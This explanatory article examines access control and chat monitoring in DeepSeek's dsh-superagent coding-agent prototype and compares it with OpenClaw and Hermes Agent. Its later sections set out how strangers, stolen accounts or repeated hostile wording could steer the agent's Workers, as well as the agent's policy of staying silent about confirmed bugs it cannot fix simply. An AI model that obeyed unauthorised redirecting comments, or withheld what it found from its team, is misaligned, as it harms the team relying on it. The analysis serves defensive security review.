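# Access control and chat monitoring in DeepSeek's dsh-superagent

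## What DeepSeek released and how the agent works

dsh-superagent is an open-source coding agent from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. An agent here means a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal or a GitHub account, to carry out tasks. Most people use coding agents one conversation at a time, in a window of their own. DeepSeek's agent works for a whole team. It takes requests on GitHub, the site where the team keeps its code, and optionally in Feishu, ByteDance's workplace chat app, and it answers with proposed changes to the code. It therefore reads messages from many people while holding an account that can act on the team's repository, the store of a project's code and its history.

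DeepSeek's Harness team, which builds the company's software for agents, published the code as deepseek-ai/dsh-superagent-prototype on the evening of 31 October 2026. A long design article in Chinese appeared the same evening. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 让 AI 管理 AI，我们实测了super-agent*, a hands-on test from the technology site known in English as Leiphone, notes that the repository held a single commit, which DeepSeek pushed 24 minutes before the article came out. Most of the English coverage followed on 1 and 2 November. Constantin (2026), in *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats*, reported that the code has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it, and that DeepSeek describes the release as a research prototype and "not an official DeepSeek product".

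雷峰网 complains that many reports nevertheless described the release as a product launch. The name may have contributed to this. Cui Tianyi, who heads DeepSeek's product department, explained on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that "super" here means "above", its older sense. A super-agent is a layer that hands out work to agents, just as an agent hands work to helpers called subagents.

The research prototype, dsh-superagent, is a bundle of plugins for DeepSeek Harness, or dsh, the open-source software for running agents that DeepSeek released in August. TechNode describes dsh as a developer preview with a web interface and reports DeepSeek's warning that the preview is changing rapidly and that updates may break compatibility.

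### One request, from message to pull request

Suppose an allowed user, someone on the team's list of people who may give the agent work, opens a bug report on GitHub and mentions the agent's account. The prototype fetches new notifications from GitHub once a minute. The host, the ordinary program around the model, enforces the lists and rules on who may start work. If the request passes, the agent opens a task and handles it in a separate session, as Constantin describes. A session is one continuous run of a model with its own working memory, so the details of this bug stay separate from those of the next one.

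In that session, the agent looks for the cause, edits the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before anyone merges it into the main code. The agent then replies in the original thread, which is the set of messages under one chat topic or pull request. A web panel lists anything that still needs a human. A person merges the change unless the team has arranged otherwise.

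In its manual, DeepSeek instructs the agent to "take as little human attention as possible". 字母榜's *详解Super Agent* (2026), a Chinese explainer that draws on the prototype's documentation, reports a rule that after receiving a request, the agent should speak again only when it has a result, needs a person to decide something, or cannot finish.

The request in this example is explicit, meaning that it is plainly addressed to the agent by someone entitled to make it. Pogorelec (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work*, lists the other ways a team can allow work. It can open a scope, which is a chat or a part of GitHub, so that anyone there may request work by mentioning the agent. It can also write a team rule that permits some kind of work without an explicit request. In default mode, the agent assesses and records requests that are not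 explicit but never accepts them, while in auto mode it may accept them.

### The Router and the Workers

DeepSeek's design uses two kinds of session behind the single account that people see. The Router talks to people and assigns tasks to the Workers, which carry them out, each in a separate session.

In the design article reprinted in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构* (2026), the DeepSeek team reports observing that one person can follow only three to five active sessions at once, so adding more agents makes supervision harder. One long session would spare people the switching, but it would work through tasks one at a time and mix up their details. Starting a fresh session for every message would let tasks run in parallel, but no session would have information about what the others were doing, and several might answer the same person. The Router is meant to keep the overview that separate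 Workers lack.

The Router can do this without understanding the tasks in depth. It has to recognize that a message is about the pricing bug rather than the login page, but the Worker figures out how to fix the bug. DeepSeek found that a lighter model is often enough for the Router, and it recommends the strongest available model for Workers, whose output determines the quality of the code. When 雷峰网 installed the prototype, the Router ran on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and the Workers on DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

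A Worker subscribes to the thread its task came from. Ordinary code then delivers later messages in that thread directly to the Worker, without a further decision by the Router. If a user settles on one fix in a chat and then asks for a different one in a pull request comment, the agent can follow the change. Several Workers can subscribe to the same thread, which gives them a chance to detect that their work is about to conflict. Workers report to the Router, and only the Router replies to people.

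The Router and Workers also have different tools in DeepSeek's design. Workers have the full set, while the Router, according to the article, could even go without Bash, the command-line tool an agent uses to run programs and change files. DeepSeek's reason is speed, because a Router that does no work itself is less likely to become a bottleneck. The article does not describe this division as a security barrier, and the public code does not follow it. 雷峰网 read the source and found that the Router does have Bash. The site considered this minor, but it has some importance for access control because the session that reads incoming requests can also run commands. Taking Bash away from the Router would remove only part of that exposure, since follow-up messages go directly to Workers, which need their tools.

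### Article, internal system and public code

Press accounts of "Super-Agent" have drawn on three different things: the design in the article, a system that DeepSeek runs internally, and the public code. The article opens by stating that it discusses architectural ideas, not existing features of DeepSeek Harness. Outside teams can install only the public code. Constantin reports, citing the README, that this code differs from the internal version and lacks some of the article's ideas.

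The most striking examples come from the internal system, which runs continuously and takes part in DeepSeek's daily development, including work on DeepSeek Harness itself. *DeepSeek 重磅发布全新 Agent 架构* (2026), from the technology site ifanr (爱范儿), describes a "silently reproduce and fix" policy that the team set up in an internal user group. When someone in the group complains of a bug, the agent tries to reproduce it in the background. It responds only if the bug is real and it has found a fairly simple fix. In one of DeepSeek's examples, the agent submitted a pull request while colleagues were still discussing what to do.

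The public code includes the components for much of this. 雷峰网 found the two layers, the message filtering and the thread subscriptions in it. The public code differs in the agent's default behavior and in the parts meant to keep the agent running for long periods.

| | Design in the article | Public code |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of work | Chats, email, calendars, GitHub, automatic test results | One GitHub repository, optionally Feishu |
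| Bash for the Router | Optional | Present |
| A bug report not addressed to the agent | The agent may investigate and propose a repair if a written policy covers the case | By default the agent records that it would have taken the work, and stops there |
| Place of operation | Model loop in the cloud, records in a database, code and files on the user's machine | No such separation |
| Supervision of long tasks | A separate "Watchdog" checks whether work is progressing or going astray | No Watchdog that uses a model to judge progress |

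The article describes a way for a session to keep taking messages while a slow job runs in the background. DeepSeek has built this into DeepSeek Harness, but it is off by default.

The third row of the table covers a point that has caused a good deal of confusion. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Drops Enhanced Coding Agent With Aim To Rival Anthropic* (2026) reported that the open-source release can monitor developers' chats and suggest solutions "without being summoned". 雷峰网 objects that this describes DeepSeek's internal instance, and it is right that the public code does not do this by default. But the public code also has an auto mode, so Bloomberg's "can" is defensible for a team that has chosen that setting.

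### What the tests measured

*DeepSeek发布最新Agent架构 让AI指挥AI* (钱, 张 and colleagues, 2026) describes a speed experiment from DeepSeek's article. In a simulated workplace with about 300 messages and about 20 requests for work, the experiment compared a Router and Workers with a single session that had a tool for calling subagents, with five runs of each. The Router and Workers completed half the tasks within 12.4 minutes and 95% within 15.7 minutes. The single session took 29.5 minutes to reach 95%.

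The comparison is less demanding than it looks. The single session could call subagents but never did in any of the five runs, so the experiment mostly compared parallel work with one session working alone, and parallel work could be expected to win. The single session's prompt was neutral, and one that pushed it to delegate might have narrowed the gap.

According to 李 (2026), in *DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构*, when the team removed direct delivery to Workers, the Router made about 30% more decisions, and the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that the system read from its cache rose from 23.23 million to 31.77 million. The Router also batches messages that arrive while it is busy into its next call to the model, which cut the model's time per decision from 6.4 seconds to 1.6. The arrangement as a whole still uses more tokens to save time. 李 cautions that the load was synthetic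 and the environment simplified, and the team did not assess the quality of real code.

None of these figures measures security. The reported results don't include how often the agent took on work it should have left alone, or how often prompt injection (text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction) succeeded. A reader would need both rates to judge the access rules. The article closes with four open questions, one of which is security and privacy.

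A month later, 雷峰网 took up that question and another from the same list: how people can step in once the sessions are out of sight. Its tester built a small ordering system in a private repository, planted several bugs, and gave the agent its own GitHub account and its own user account on the computer. To test parallel work first, the tester filed five bug reports within six seconds, each mentioning the agent. Three minutes later, no Worker had started and no error had appeared, although the prototype's database showed that it had read all five reports.

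The fault came from the timing of the host's checks. The prototype checks for notifications every 60 seconds and accepts a new report only if it was created after the previous check started. But GitHub's notifications arrived about 20 seconds after the reports. For example, if a report is filed 50 seconds after one check, its notification arrives at 70 seconds and misses the check at 60. The check at 120 finds the notification but discards the report because it was created before the 60-second mark. The tester roughly estimated that the prototype would discard about a third of reports filed at random moments. Users had reported the fault on the day of release, and one posted a patch on 3 November, but by 1 December only other users had replied to them.

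When the tester mentioned the agent again in a comment under each report, all five requests went through. Acknowledgements began after about 83 seconds, five Workers ran at once, and the last reply saying a change was ready to merge came 3 minutes and 38 seconds after the last comment. All five pull requests passed acceptance tests that the Workers had not seen, and each changed only the faulty file and its test file. These results are better evidence of coding ability than DeepSeek's simulation, though fixing five easy bugs in a six-module program is not a demanding test.

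Legitimate requests were lost in that trial, which is not evidence of how readily the agent accepts illegitimate ones. 雷峰网 was less favourable on the two open questions, concluding that human intervention and the control of security permissions both had clear gaps. The agent could accept a change of instructions mid-task, but it neither answered nor asked questions.

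## Who may assign work to the agent

The prototype starts work only when an allowed user asks for it or a rule the team wrote beforehand covers it. Constantin found this principle in the project's philosophy document and connects it with DeepSeek's warning that a shared agent can drain everyone's attention. DeepSeek's stated worry is interruption, but these conditions also have to prevent unauthorized people from giving the agent work. When a request qualifies, the prototype gives the task its own working directory, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026).

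Ordinary code can check the first ground exactly, because the host only has to compare the sender's account with the list of allowed users. Pogorelec reports that because the host makes this check, the text of a message cannot expand what the agent may do.

A team rule is harder to check. Suppose a team lets the agent fix small bugs reported in a certain chat. The host can confirm that a message came from that chat, but it takes judgment to decide whether "the export is being odd again" is a bug report and whether the bug is small. In DeepSeek's design, as 字母榜 describes it, fixed rules first determine which groups, people and bots count. A model then checks the remaining messages against a plain-language policy, which the team can change by editing a prompt. If the public code works the same way, the host can enforce limits on where a request comes from and who sends it, but the limits on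 the work itself depend on how a model interprets the policy.

A rule can also let people give the agent work unintentionally. Under the "silently reproduce and fix" policy in DeepSeek's internal user group, a colleague's complaint about a bug was enough to start the agent working on it. A team that writes such a rule for a chat should therefore check who is in the chat, much as it would before letting every member assign work directly.

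### Opened scopes

The list of allowed users names people, whereas an opened scope names a place and lets whoever is there request work with a mention.

The table shows what happens in the main cases in default mode and in auto mode. A stranger here is anyone not on the list.

| Case | Default mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| An allowed user mentions the agent | The agent accepts the request | The agent accepts the request |
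| A stranger mentions the agent in a closed scope | No work starts; **unclear** whether the agent records the request | **Unclear** |
| A stranger mentions the agent in an opened scope | The agent accepts the request | The agent accepts the request |
| A team rule covers the work, but nobody has explicitly asked for it | The agent records the case and does no work | The agent may accept the work |
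| A stranger follows up on an earlier request without mentioning the agent | The agent records the follow-up and does not act on it | The agent may accept it; **unclear** whether a team rule must cover it |

A stranger's mention of the agent in a closed scope does not fit neatly into any category Pogorelec describes. Her examples of requests that are not explicit are an unaddressed message, a bot's message and an unlisted person's follow-up. A stranger's mention is addressed to the agent, but the stranger has no right to make the request. The host may discard the mention before any model sees it, in which case nothing happens in either mode. It may instead treat the mention like other requests that are not explicit, in which case an agent in auto mode could accept it if a team rule covered the work. Switching to auto mode would then give some strangers access that the closed scope had seemed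 to deny them.

Two other entries in the table rest on inference. Pogorelec describes the right to request work in an opened scope without tying it to a mode, and the table assumes that such a mention counts as explicit. The entry for team rules is also uncertain. Under DeepSeek's philosophy document, a team rule is sufficient grounds for work, but in default mode the agent accepts only explicit requests. Most likely, a rule has no practical effect until the team switches to auto mode, so a team whose first rule does nothing may be seeing this behaviour rather than a fault.

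In an opened scope, a stranger can start a task by mentioning the agent. But if they then add "please keep the old file format too" without a mention, the agent in default mode would apparently not act on the follow-up. Mentioning the agent again should fix this.

### Who decides who is in the scope

Once a team has opened a chat, whoever can add members to it decides who can assign work. If the chat's settings let every member invite others, every member has that power. Someone who adds a designer to discuss the colour of a button also lets the designer use a coding agent, perhaps without knowing it. In a private repository, whoever grants access to the code decides. That person is at least used to making access decisions, but they usually decide who may read or change the code and may not have the agent in mind.

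A public repository has no such gatekeeper, so anyone with a GitHub account can normally file a bug report, comment on it and mention another account. If "anyone in it" means anyone who can post, then opening a public repository's bug reports lets every GitHub account holder assign work to the agent.

Pogorelec's account of the documentation fits this reading, and she mentions no exception for public repositories. But the wording suits chats, which have member lists, better than GitHub. People "in" a public repository could be everyone who can comment or only the collaborators to whom the owner has given access. The trial by 雷峰网 doesn't settle this, because its tester used a private repository, where strangers cannot comment. A team with a public repository is safer assuming that anyone who can comment can assign work to the agent, until it has read the relevant code or tried a request from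 an outside account.

People can already copy a public repository, change the copy and submit a pull request. The opened scope also lets strangers use the team's own agent, which works at the team's expense in a session with a terminal. A hundred frivolous requests could use up much of the team's model budget before anyone reviewed any code. Some open-source projects might still accept the risk for narrow purposes, since users could then get small bugs fixed without waiting for a volunteer to read the report. GitHub also lets maintainers temporarily restrict comments to collaborators, which would stop strangers' requests to the agent along with everything else they post.

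### Guests, former staff and stolen accounts

Guests pose a milder version of the membership problem. If a company lets a contractor or customer join an opened chat, that person can request work on the same terms as an employee. The team can avoid this by keeping the chat closed and naming the people it wants as allowed users, but it must then maintain the list.

Former staff may still be on the list of allowed users after they leave. The company normally closes a departing employee's Feishu account, which ends any access through chat. GitHub accounts, however, usually belong to the individual and stay with them between jobs. Removing a former colleague from a private repository stops requests there, but they can still comment in a public one. If their account is still on the list, the host would treat a mention from it as an explicit request, which works in every mode.

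A stolen account passes the same check, because the host can verify only the account, not who is using it. The thief may also gain more than the account's own permissions. If the account's owner may comment on the repository but not change it, while the agent can do both, the thief can ask the agent to propose changes through its own account. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Colleagues might notice a strange request in the thread, but DeepSeek designed the agent to post rarely, so few messages from it would alert them.

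### Roles, editing rights and matching identities

The press accounts of DeepSeek's documentation do not specify whether all users on the list have the same rights. Pogorelec describes a single list and mentions no permission levels within it. If there are none, a team that adds an intern to the list so that the intern can request spelling corrections also lets the intern request changes to the payment code. The team could tell people what they may request, but the host would not enforce those limits.

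Neither Pogorelec nor Constantin identifies who can edit the lists and rules, although anyone who can edit them effectively controls all other access. If the prototype stores them in the repository, anyone who can merge a change there can alter them, and the agent could propose a change in a pull request. If it stores them in a file on the computer that runs the host, any person or program that can write to that file can alter them. The Router and the Workers can all run commands, so they may be able to write to it unless the operating system prevents them. The tester at 雷峰网 gave the agent its own user account on the computer, a common way of separating a program from other files. This would protect the lists only if they belonged to a different user account.

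It is also unclear how the prototype matches a person's Feishu account to their GitHub account. This matters whenever a task moves from a chat to a pull request, because the host must then establish whether a commenter may give instructions.

The agent could keep a separate list of permitted users for each service. It would not need to match accounts across services, but the team would have to remove a departing colleague twice. A single list with both accounts beside each person's name would make removal simpler, but one wrong entry would give a stranger a colleague's rights. A list that stores GitHub usernames instead of permanent account numbers could also come to authorize a stranger, because GitHub lets others claim a username after its owner changes it.

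The code is public, so a team can look for these answers in the source. The team can also test many of the cases with a second account before connecting the agent to an important repository.

### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent

Two other open-source agents available through Feishu have more fully documented access rules. OpenClaw is a general assistant that works through chat apps. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is similar. The company's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026) describes it as a personal agent with one trusted operator. Both can be useful in a group, but neither is designed primarily for a whole team to direct one agent, as DeepSeek's is.

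OpenClaw's *Feishu access control* sets out separate rules for direct messages and group chats. As of September 2026, the default for direct messages was pairing, in which an unknown person who writes to the agent receives a code that the operator must approve from the command line before the conversation can continue. The operator can instead choose "allowlist", which admits only listed people, or "open". The "open" setting also requires an asterisk in the list, standing for every user, so one mistaken word in the settings cannot open the agent to the public.

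The group default is also called "allowlist", but this list names groups. Once the operator has admitted a group, anyone in it can get a response by mentioning the agent, unless the operator adds a second list of permitted senders. This is close to what DeepSeek calls opening a scope. OpenClaw's own "open" setting is much broader, since it lets the agent respond in every group. By default, this setting doesn't require a mention, because some messages, such as images, cannot carry one.

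Hermes uses "allowlist" to mean a list of people. According to Nous Research's *Feishu / Lark Setup*, as of November 2026 the default group policy admitted only mentions from users on the list. Before processing a message, Hermes checks the list for the sender's open_id, an identifier that Feishu assigns. Under Hermes's "open" policy, any user in any group may make a request but must still mention Hermes. An operator who moved from Hermes to OpenClaw and assumed that "allowlist" or "open" meant the same thing in both would let in more people than intended.

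| | dsh-superagent | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can give it work in a group by default | Allowed users who mention it | Anyone who mentions it in a listed group | Allowed users who mention it |
| Direct messages by default | Unclear | The operator approves a pairing code | Conflicting guidance when the list is empty |
| What opening does | Anyone in the opened scope can request work with a mention | Anyone in any group can use it, without a mention | Anyone in any group can use it with a mention |
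| Messages from other bots by default | It never accepts them as requests | It ignores them | It ignores them |

Nous Research's documentation is inconsistent about whether Hermes accepts direct messages when the operator has listed no users. In groups, Hermes rejects every human message in this case. Direct messages skip the group check, and Nous Research warns on the Feishu page that with an empty list "anyone who can reach the bot may be able to use it". But its *secure hermes on a work machine* describes a stricter default, where Hermes denies all users unless the operator has configured a list or chosen to allow everyone. An April 2026 copy of its security guide matches this. In that guide, Hermes checks, in order, for a setting that admits everyone on the platform, an approved pairing, the person's name on a platform or general list, and a setting that admits everyone everywhere, and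 refuses the person if it finds none of these.

The two accounts may be compatible if direct messages skip only the group check and still go through the general one. In that case, the warning on the Feishu page overstates the risk. An operator who fills in the list does not need to resolve this.

Hermes has more ways to give people different rights than Pogorelec reports for dsh-superagent. Its operator can name administrators, who may manage the agent's settings, and can set a different access rule for each group, such as admitting only administrators, admitting everyone or blocking particular people. The security policy, though, gives all ordinary authorised users equal trust. Nous Research's *Security* lists eight layers of protection. The first controls who can talk to the agent, and the second requires human approval for destructive commands. On Feishu, the approval request is a card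 with buttons that only an allowed user can answer, so the same list determines who can assign work and who can approve destructive commands.

A message to everyone in a Feishu group counts as a mention in Hermes but not in OpenClaw, so an allowed user's announcement to the whole group could set Hermes to work by accident. If an operator lets other bots take part, OpenClaw still applies its lists of senders, while Hermes's list of allowed users covers only humans. If another bot copied messages from a public support form into the group, outsiders might reach Hermes without being on any list.

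Strict defaults also protect only the operators who keep them. A third-party guide to using OpenClaw on Feishu recommends the "open" setting with an asterisk as a way to skip pairing. In a security review on ClawHub, a directory of OpenClaw add-ons, the reviewer rated this a medium-severity concern and advised users to keep pairing or name specific people. Users of dsh-superagent may be similarly tempted, because opening a chat once is easier than updating a list each time somebody joins or leaves the team.

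## What happens to messages that are not addressed to the agent

Pogorelec describes three kinds of message that are not explicit requests: those addressed to nobody in particular, those from bots, and follow-ups from people who are not allowed users. In default mode, the agent assesses these messages and records the ones it would have accepted, without acting on them. She reports advice to review these records before switching to auto mode, in which the agent may act on such messages.

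Unaddressed messages are probably the most common of the three and the hardest to interpret. "The export is dropping rows again" could be a bug report, a complaint, or a remark to a colleague who is already fixing it. Bots' messages are usually clearer, since many teams' bots post failed tests or crash alerts in a regular format. But one outage can produce fifty alerts, and two agents that treat each other's replies as requests could trigger each other indefinitely. A follow-up concerns an existing task, so the agent has to determine whether the sender may change it.

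Engineers often test systems this way, running them on real input without letting them act, and call it shadow mode. A model still reads each message it assesses, which uses tokens and sends the text to wherever the model runs. Default mode only prevents the agent from acting on messages, so a team that doesn't want it to read a chat has to exclude that chat.

Unrequested work also needs a team rule, so a team that has written no rules will probably find few records or none. The team would need to write a rule first and then use default mode to see which messages match it.

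Pogorelec's account does not make clear whether a team can turn on auto mode for individual chats. If one setting covers all chats, turning it on so the agent can pick up bug reports in one chat would also let it consider bots' messages and strangers' follow-ups in every other chat it monitors.

### The two-stage filter

According to 李's summary of DeepSeek's design article, most activity in a team's chats and on its code platform needs nothing from the agent, and asking a model about every message would be slow and expensive. The design therefore has ordinary code check the source, group and sender first. For each source, the code can respond only to explicit requests, treat messages as candidates for work, or ignore them.

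Only the candidates reach the model, which judges them against the team's plain-language policies.

The code stage gives the same answer every time, so its mistakes are mostly in the settings, such as a group that someone forgot to remove, and anyone who can read the settings can find them. The model stage's mistakes are harder to find because reading the policy doesn't show how the model will judge a particular message. For example, the model might accept "the export is broken" but pass over "the export hates me today".

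The model's answer also depends on how much of the conversation it sees. A message like "same here" is unclear without the one above it. DeepSeek's article proposes giving the model a summary and then nearby material, such as neighbouring messages and the message being replied to. The system would truncate long texts and let the model fetch the rest with a tool. This saves space, but a long bug report might end with "never mind, my mistake", and a model that did not fetch the ending would treat the bug as real.

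Records can go out of date quickly because a team can change a policy by editing a prompt. If a team changes "fix small bugs" to "fix bugs and small annoyances", the records it reviewed last week describe the old policy. The safe course is to return to default mode after such a change and collect new records.

雷峰网 found message filtering in the public code, but the settings its article describes do not exactly match the prototype's modes. Under "respond only to explicit requests", the code would drop an unaddressed bug report before it reached any model. In default mode, the prototype assesses such a report, and seems to treat it as a candidate before withholding acceptance at the end. A team that wants some sources ignored altogether would need to check that the public code offers that setting.

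### From a complaint to a pull request

The "silently reproduce and fix" policy in DeepSeek's internal user group shows what the filter is for. 爱范儿 reports that the policy covers discussions of possible changes as well as bug reports.

This hypothetical example follows the steps described by 字母榜. Someone in the group writes that a command crashes when a folder name contains a space. Code confirms that the group and the sender qualify. The model then classifies the message as covered by the policy, and the Router gives the task to a Worker. Up to this point, the agent has sent nothing to the group.

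The Worker tries to reproduce the crash in its own workspace. If it cannot, it stops without telling the group. If it can, it looks for the cause and a fix. If the fix is complicated, it also stops without telling the group. If the fix is fairly simple, it opens a pull request, which a person then reviews.

The public code in default mode would stop before any Worker tried to reproduce the crash.

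DeepSeek borrowed the idea from processors, which carry out some instructions before it is clear whether the program will need the results, then discard any that it doesn't. The agent likewise uses computing power on attempts that may produce nothing useful. 字母榜 contrasts this with an ordinary agent that says it is analysing the problem, posts its progress ten minutes later, and reports after half an hour that it could not reproduce the bug, interrupting the chat three times without a result.

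Staying silent makes sense when the agent has found nothing, but it is harder to defend when the Worker has confirmed a bug and cannot fix it simply. Under this policy, the agent does not report the bug or any cause it may have found, so a colleague must reproduce the bug again. A team could avoid this by adding a sentence to the policy that tells the agent to file a short report in such cases.

Silence can also lead to duplicate work, because a colleague who starts on the same bug can't tell that a Worker is already handling it. A pull request that arrives during a discussion, as in DeepSeek's example, saves time if people settle on the same solution. Otherwise they have an extra pull request to read and close.

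### Who may redirect a task

李 explains that the Router can still see later messages that go straight to a Worker, but it assigns only messages from threads that no Worker has subscribed to. If a new message goes beyond the task, the Worker can unsubscribe or hand the message back to the Router. The Worker therefore decides, while working, whether a comment changes what it should do.

Some people in a thread may not be allowed to start the task being discussed there. Suppose Ana, an allowed user, asks for a fix in a private chat with six members. The Worker opens a pull request and subscribes to its thread too. Everyone who can comment on the pull request can now send messages to the Worker, including strangers if the repository is public. A stranger could comment, "It would be simpler to remove the check altogether." If being in the thread were enough to direct the Worker, that stranger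 could control the fix without being allowed to request it.

The filter gives some protection against this, since messages pass through it before the system delivers them. But it determines whether a message from this source deserves attention. A customer's comment may well deserve attention as a bug report without giving the customer any right to change Ana's task. 李's account doesn't describe a separate check for whether a sender has that right.

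Pogorelec's third example is the best evidence about the public code. In default mode, the agent does not accept a follow-up from an unlisted person, even in a thread it follows. Auto mode removes this guarantee.

Her wording also implies that a follow-up from an allowed user counts, perhaps even without a mention. In 雷峰网's trial, the agent accepted changed instructions partway through a task, which is consistent with this. But the tester could already assign work, so the trial does not show what happens when someone without that permission tries to change a task.

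The effect of the stranger's comment also depends on which session assesses it. If a separate model call reads the comment and the Worker never receives it, the comment is unlikely to affect the work. If the host passes it to the Worker with a note that the sender has no authority, the outcome depends partly on whether the Worker follows the note. A Worker with access to GitHub may also open the pull request and read comments that the host did not deliver.

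Allowed users can also contradict each other. If Ana wants the old file format kept and Ben, who is also on the list, comments that it should be removed, both have made a valid request. Neither Pogorelec nor 李 mentions a rule for whose instruction the agent should follow. A human colleague would ask, but the agent in 雷峰网's trial did not ask questions. Ben may not have meant his comment as an instruction, since people reviewing code often think aloud in the same thread.

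A team can check the most important of these cases in a few minutes, using a second GitHub account that is not on the list and a pull request that the agent is still working on. A comment from that account could ask for a harmless, visible change, such as renaming a variable. In default mode, the name should stay the same. Repeating the test in auto mode would show how much the mode affects the result.

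### Reviewing the records

The records are meant to help a team decide whether auto mode would cause too much unwanted work. Even a model that seems accurate can cause too much. In a hypothetical team, 8 of the 400 chat messages sent each day report real bugs. A model that accepts 90% of the bug reports and wrongly accepts 1% of the other messages would create 7.2 wanted tasks a day (90% of 8) and 3.9 unwanted ones (1% of 392).

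More than a third of the agent's tasks would therefore be mistakes, although the model is right about 99% of ordinary messages. There are so many ordinary messages that even a small share of them adds up. The proportion changes a good deal with the mix of messages:

| Invented case | Messages a day | Real bugs | Wanted tasks | Unwanted tasks | Share unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the team's chats | 400 | 8 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 35% |
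| The same chats in a quiet week | 400 | 2 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 69% |
| Only the chats where people report bugs | 100 | 8 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 11% |

In the last row, the code has excluded 300 messages from chats where nobody reports bugs, but the model is no better than before. DeepSeek justifies the code filter by its speed and low cost, but the filter can also prevent most of the unwanted tasks.

An unwanted task is not always a serious problem. Under a policy like "silently reproduce and fix", most of the four would probably end with a Worker failing to find a bug and saying nothing. The team would pay for the tokens and might never notice the mistakes once auto mode is on, which is a good reason to look for them beforehand.

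Suppose the team checks 300 records and finds that the agent was right to accept every one. If 1% of its acceptances were mistakes, the chance of seeing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases. If the team found one mistake in the 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

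This limit applies to the records, which Pogorelec describes as containing only messages the agent would have accepted. It is hard to meet. The invented example produces about 11 records a day, so collecting 300 would take 27 days, and the reviewer would probably find a mistake on the first day. To get the share of unwanted tasks in those chats below 1%, the model could wrongly accept only about one in 5,400 ordinary messages.

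Checking 300 messages picked at random from the chats would be much quicker but would prove less. Even if the model made no mistakes on them, its error rate could still be just under 1% of all messages, which is almost four mistakes a day, or about as many unwanted tasks as in the example. The sample would also contain only around six real bug reports, and a model that caught all six could still miss more than a third of such reports in the long run.

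The records do not show missed bugs, so someone has to compare them with the bugs that people reported. A missing record does not prove that the model misjudged the message, because the timing fault that 雷峰网 discovered makes the prototype discard some new GitHub reports before assessing them.

The calculation also assumes that the records are representative and independent of one another. Forty complaints about the same outage are closer to one test than to forty. Records from a calm fortnight may not represent the week of a major release, and a new model behind the Router could produce different results for the same messages. Default mode stops before any work begins, so the records don't show what the Workers would have done with the tasks.

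The 1% limit applies only to messages that people wrote for ordinary reasons, not to hostile ones. Someone trying to misuse the agent can choose the wording and keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker may do better by finding a wording that works every time. No colleague would have written that wording by accident, so it would not appear among the 300 records. To learn how the agent handles hostile messages, a team has to write some and send them from an account that is not on the list. Even if those all fail, others might work.

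## What the agent reads in team chats and where that text can go

The rules on allowed users, scopes and modes mostly limit what the agent does, not what it reads. A limit on reading has to take effect before a message reaches the model. A diagram of DeepSeek Harness on the technology site Habr shows the permission layer after the model, where it checks the model's tool calls. That layer can block a command, but by then the model has already received the text.

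For example, someone in a private Feishu chat with eight members might write, "Export crashes again for Helga Brandt at Nordlicht. They'll cancel if we don't fix it before the renewal." The message contains a bug report, a customer's name and the fact that the company may lose a contract. A Worker needs only the bug report but also receives the other details.

| Step | Who can see the text | How long it may remain | Basis |
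|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery by Feishu | Chat members, Feishu's operator, the host | Depends on the company's Feishu settings | Inferred from Feishu's permissions |
| Filtering by code | The host | Unclear | Filter reported, logging unclear |
| Assessment | Whoever runs the model | Depends on the provider's terms | Use of a model inferred for default mode |
| Record of a message the agent would have accepted | Reviewers and anyone with access to the storage | No reported limit | Record reported, contents unclear |
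| Router's memory | Whoever runs the Router's model, possibly people in other chats | No reported limit | Memory reported for the design, disclosure inferred |
| Worker's session | Whoever runs the Worker's model | No reported limit | Session reported, retention unclear |
| Pull request | Collaborators, or everyone if the repository is public | Indefinitely | Pull request reported, disclosure of chat text inferred |

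### Which messages Feishu delivers

A Feishu bot is an app that a company registers on Feishu's developer platform. The setup notes for *clawd-feishu*, a plugin that connects OpenClaw to Feishu, tell the operator to grant the app permissions and then subscribe it to events. Three of Feishu's permissions determine which new messages a bot receives:

| Feishu permission | Messages the bot receives |
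|---|---|
| `im:message.p2p_msg:readonly` | Direct messages to the bot |
| `im:message.group_at_msg:readonly` | Group messages that mention the bot |
| `im:message.group_msg` | Every message in the groups the bot has joined |

Feishu classes the permission to receive group messages not addressed to a bot as sensitive, and a company administrator normally has to approve it. Press accounts do not list the permissions that dsh-superagent requests. But the prototype can assess unaddressed group messages only if Feishu delivers them, so a team using that feature has almost certainly granted this permission.

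This permission belongs to the app and covers every group the bot has joined. A team that wants the bot to read its bug-report chat but not a chat about salaries has to keep the bot out of the salary chat. Members may see the bot in their group without realising that it receives everything they write.

If the team grants only the permission for mentions, the message about Helga Brandt never reaches the host, even if the agent's settings are wrong. The team loses unrequested bug fixes in chat and may also lose useful context. For example, when someone mentions the agent and writes "can you fix this?", the agent may not be able to see the earlier message that explains "this".

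Feishu can send messages to a web address or over a connection that the agent's machine opens, the method used in Nous Research's sample settings for Hermes. Either way, the host ends up with readable text.

### Assessment and records

The second real limit on what the agent reads is the code filter, which can be set to ignore a chat. The host still receives that chat's messages, though, and could log them before discarding them.

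If the team treats the chat as a source of possible work, something has to decide whether the message describes a bug. Pogorelec does not specify whether a model does this in default mode, but one very probably does, because fixed rules could not reliably separate a bug report from a complaint about a customer. The text about Nordlicht's contract therefore probably goes to the model's provider even though no work starts.

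It is also unclear what the resulting record contains. A reviewer needs at least enough information to find the message. If the record holds only a link, the reviewer has to be a member of the chat to read the message, and deleting the message in Feishu removes the text. If the record holds a copy, someone outside the chat could read it, and the copy would remain after the original was deleted. Pogorelec gives no retention period for either.

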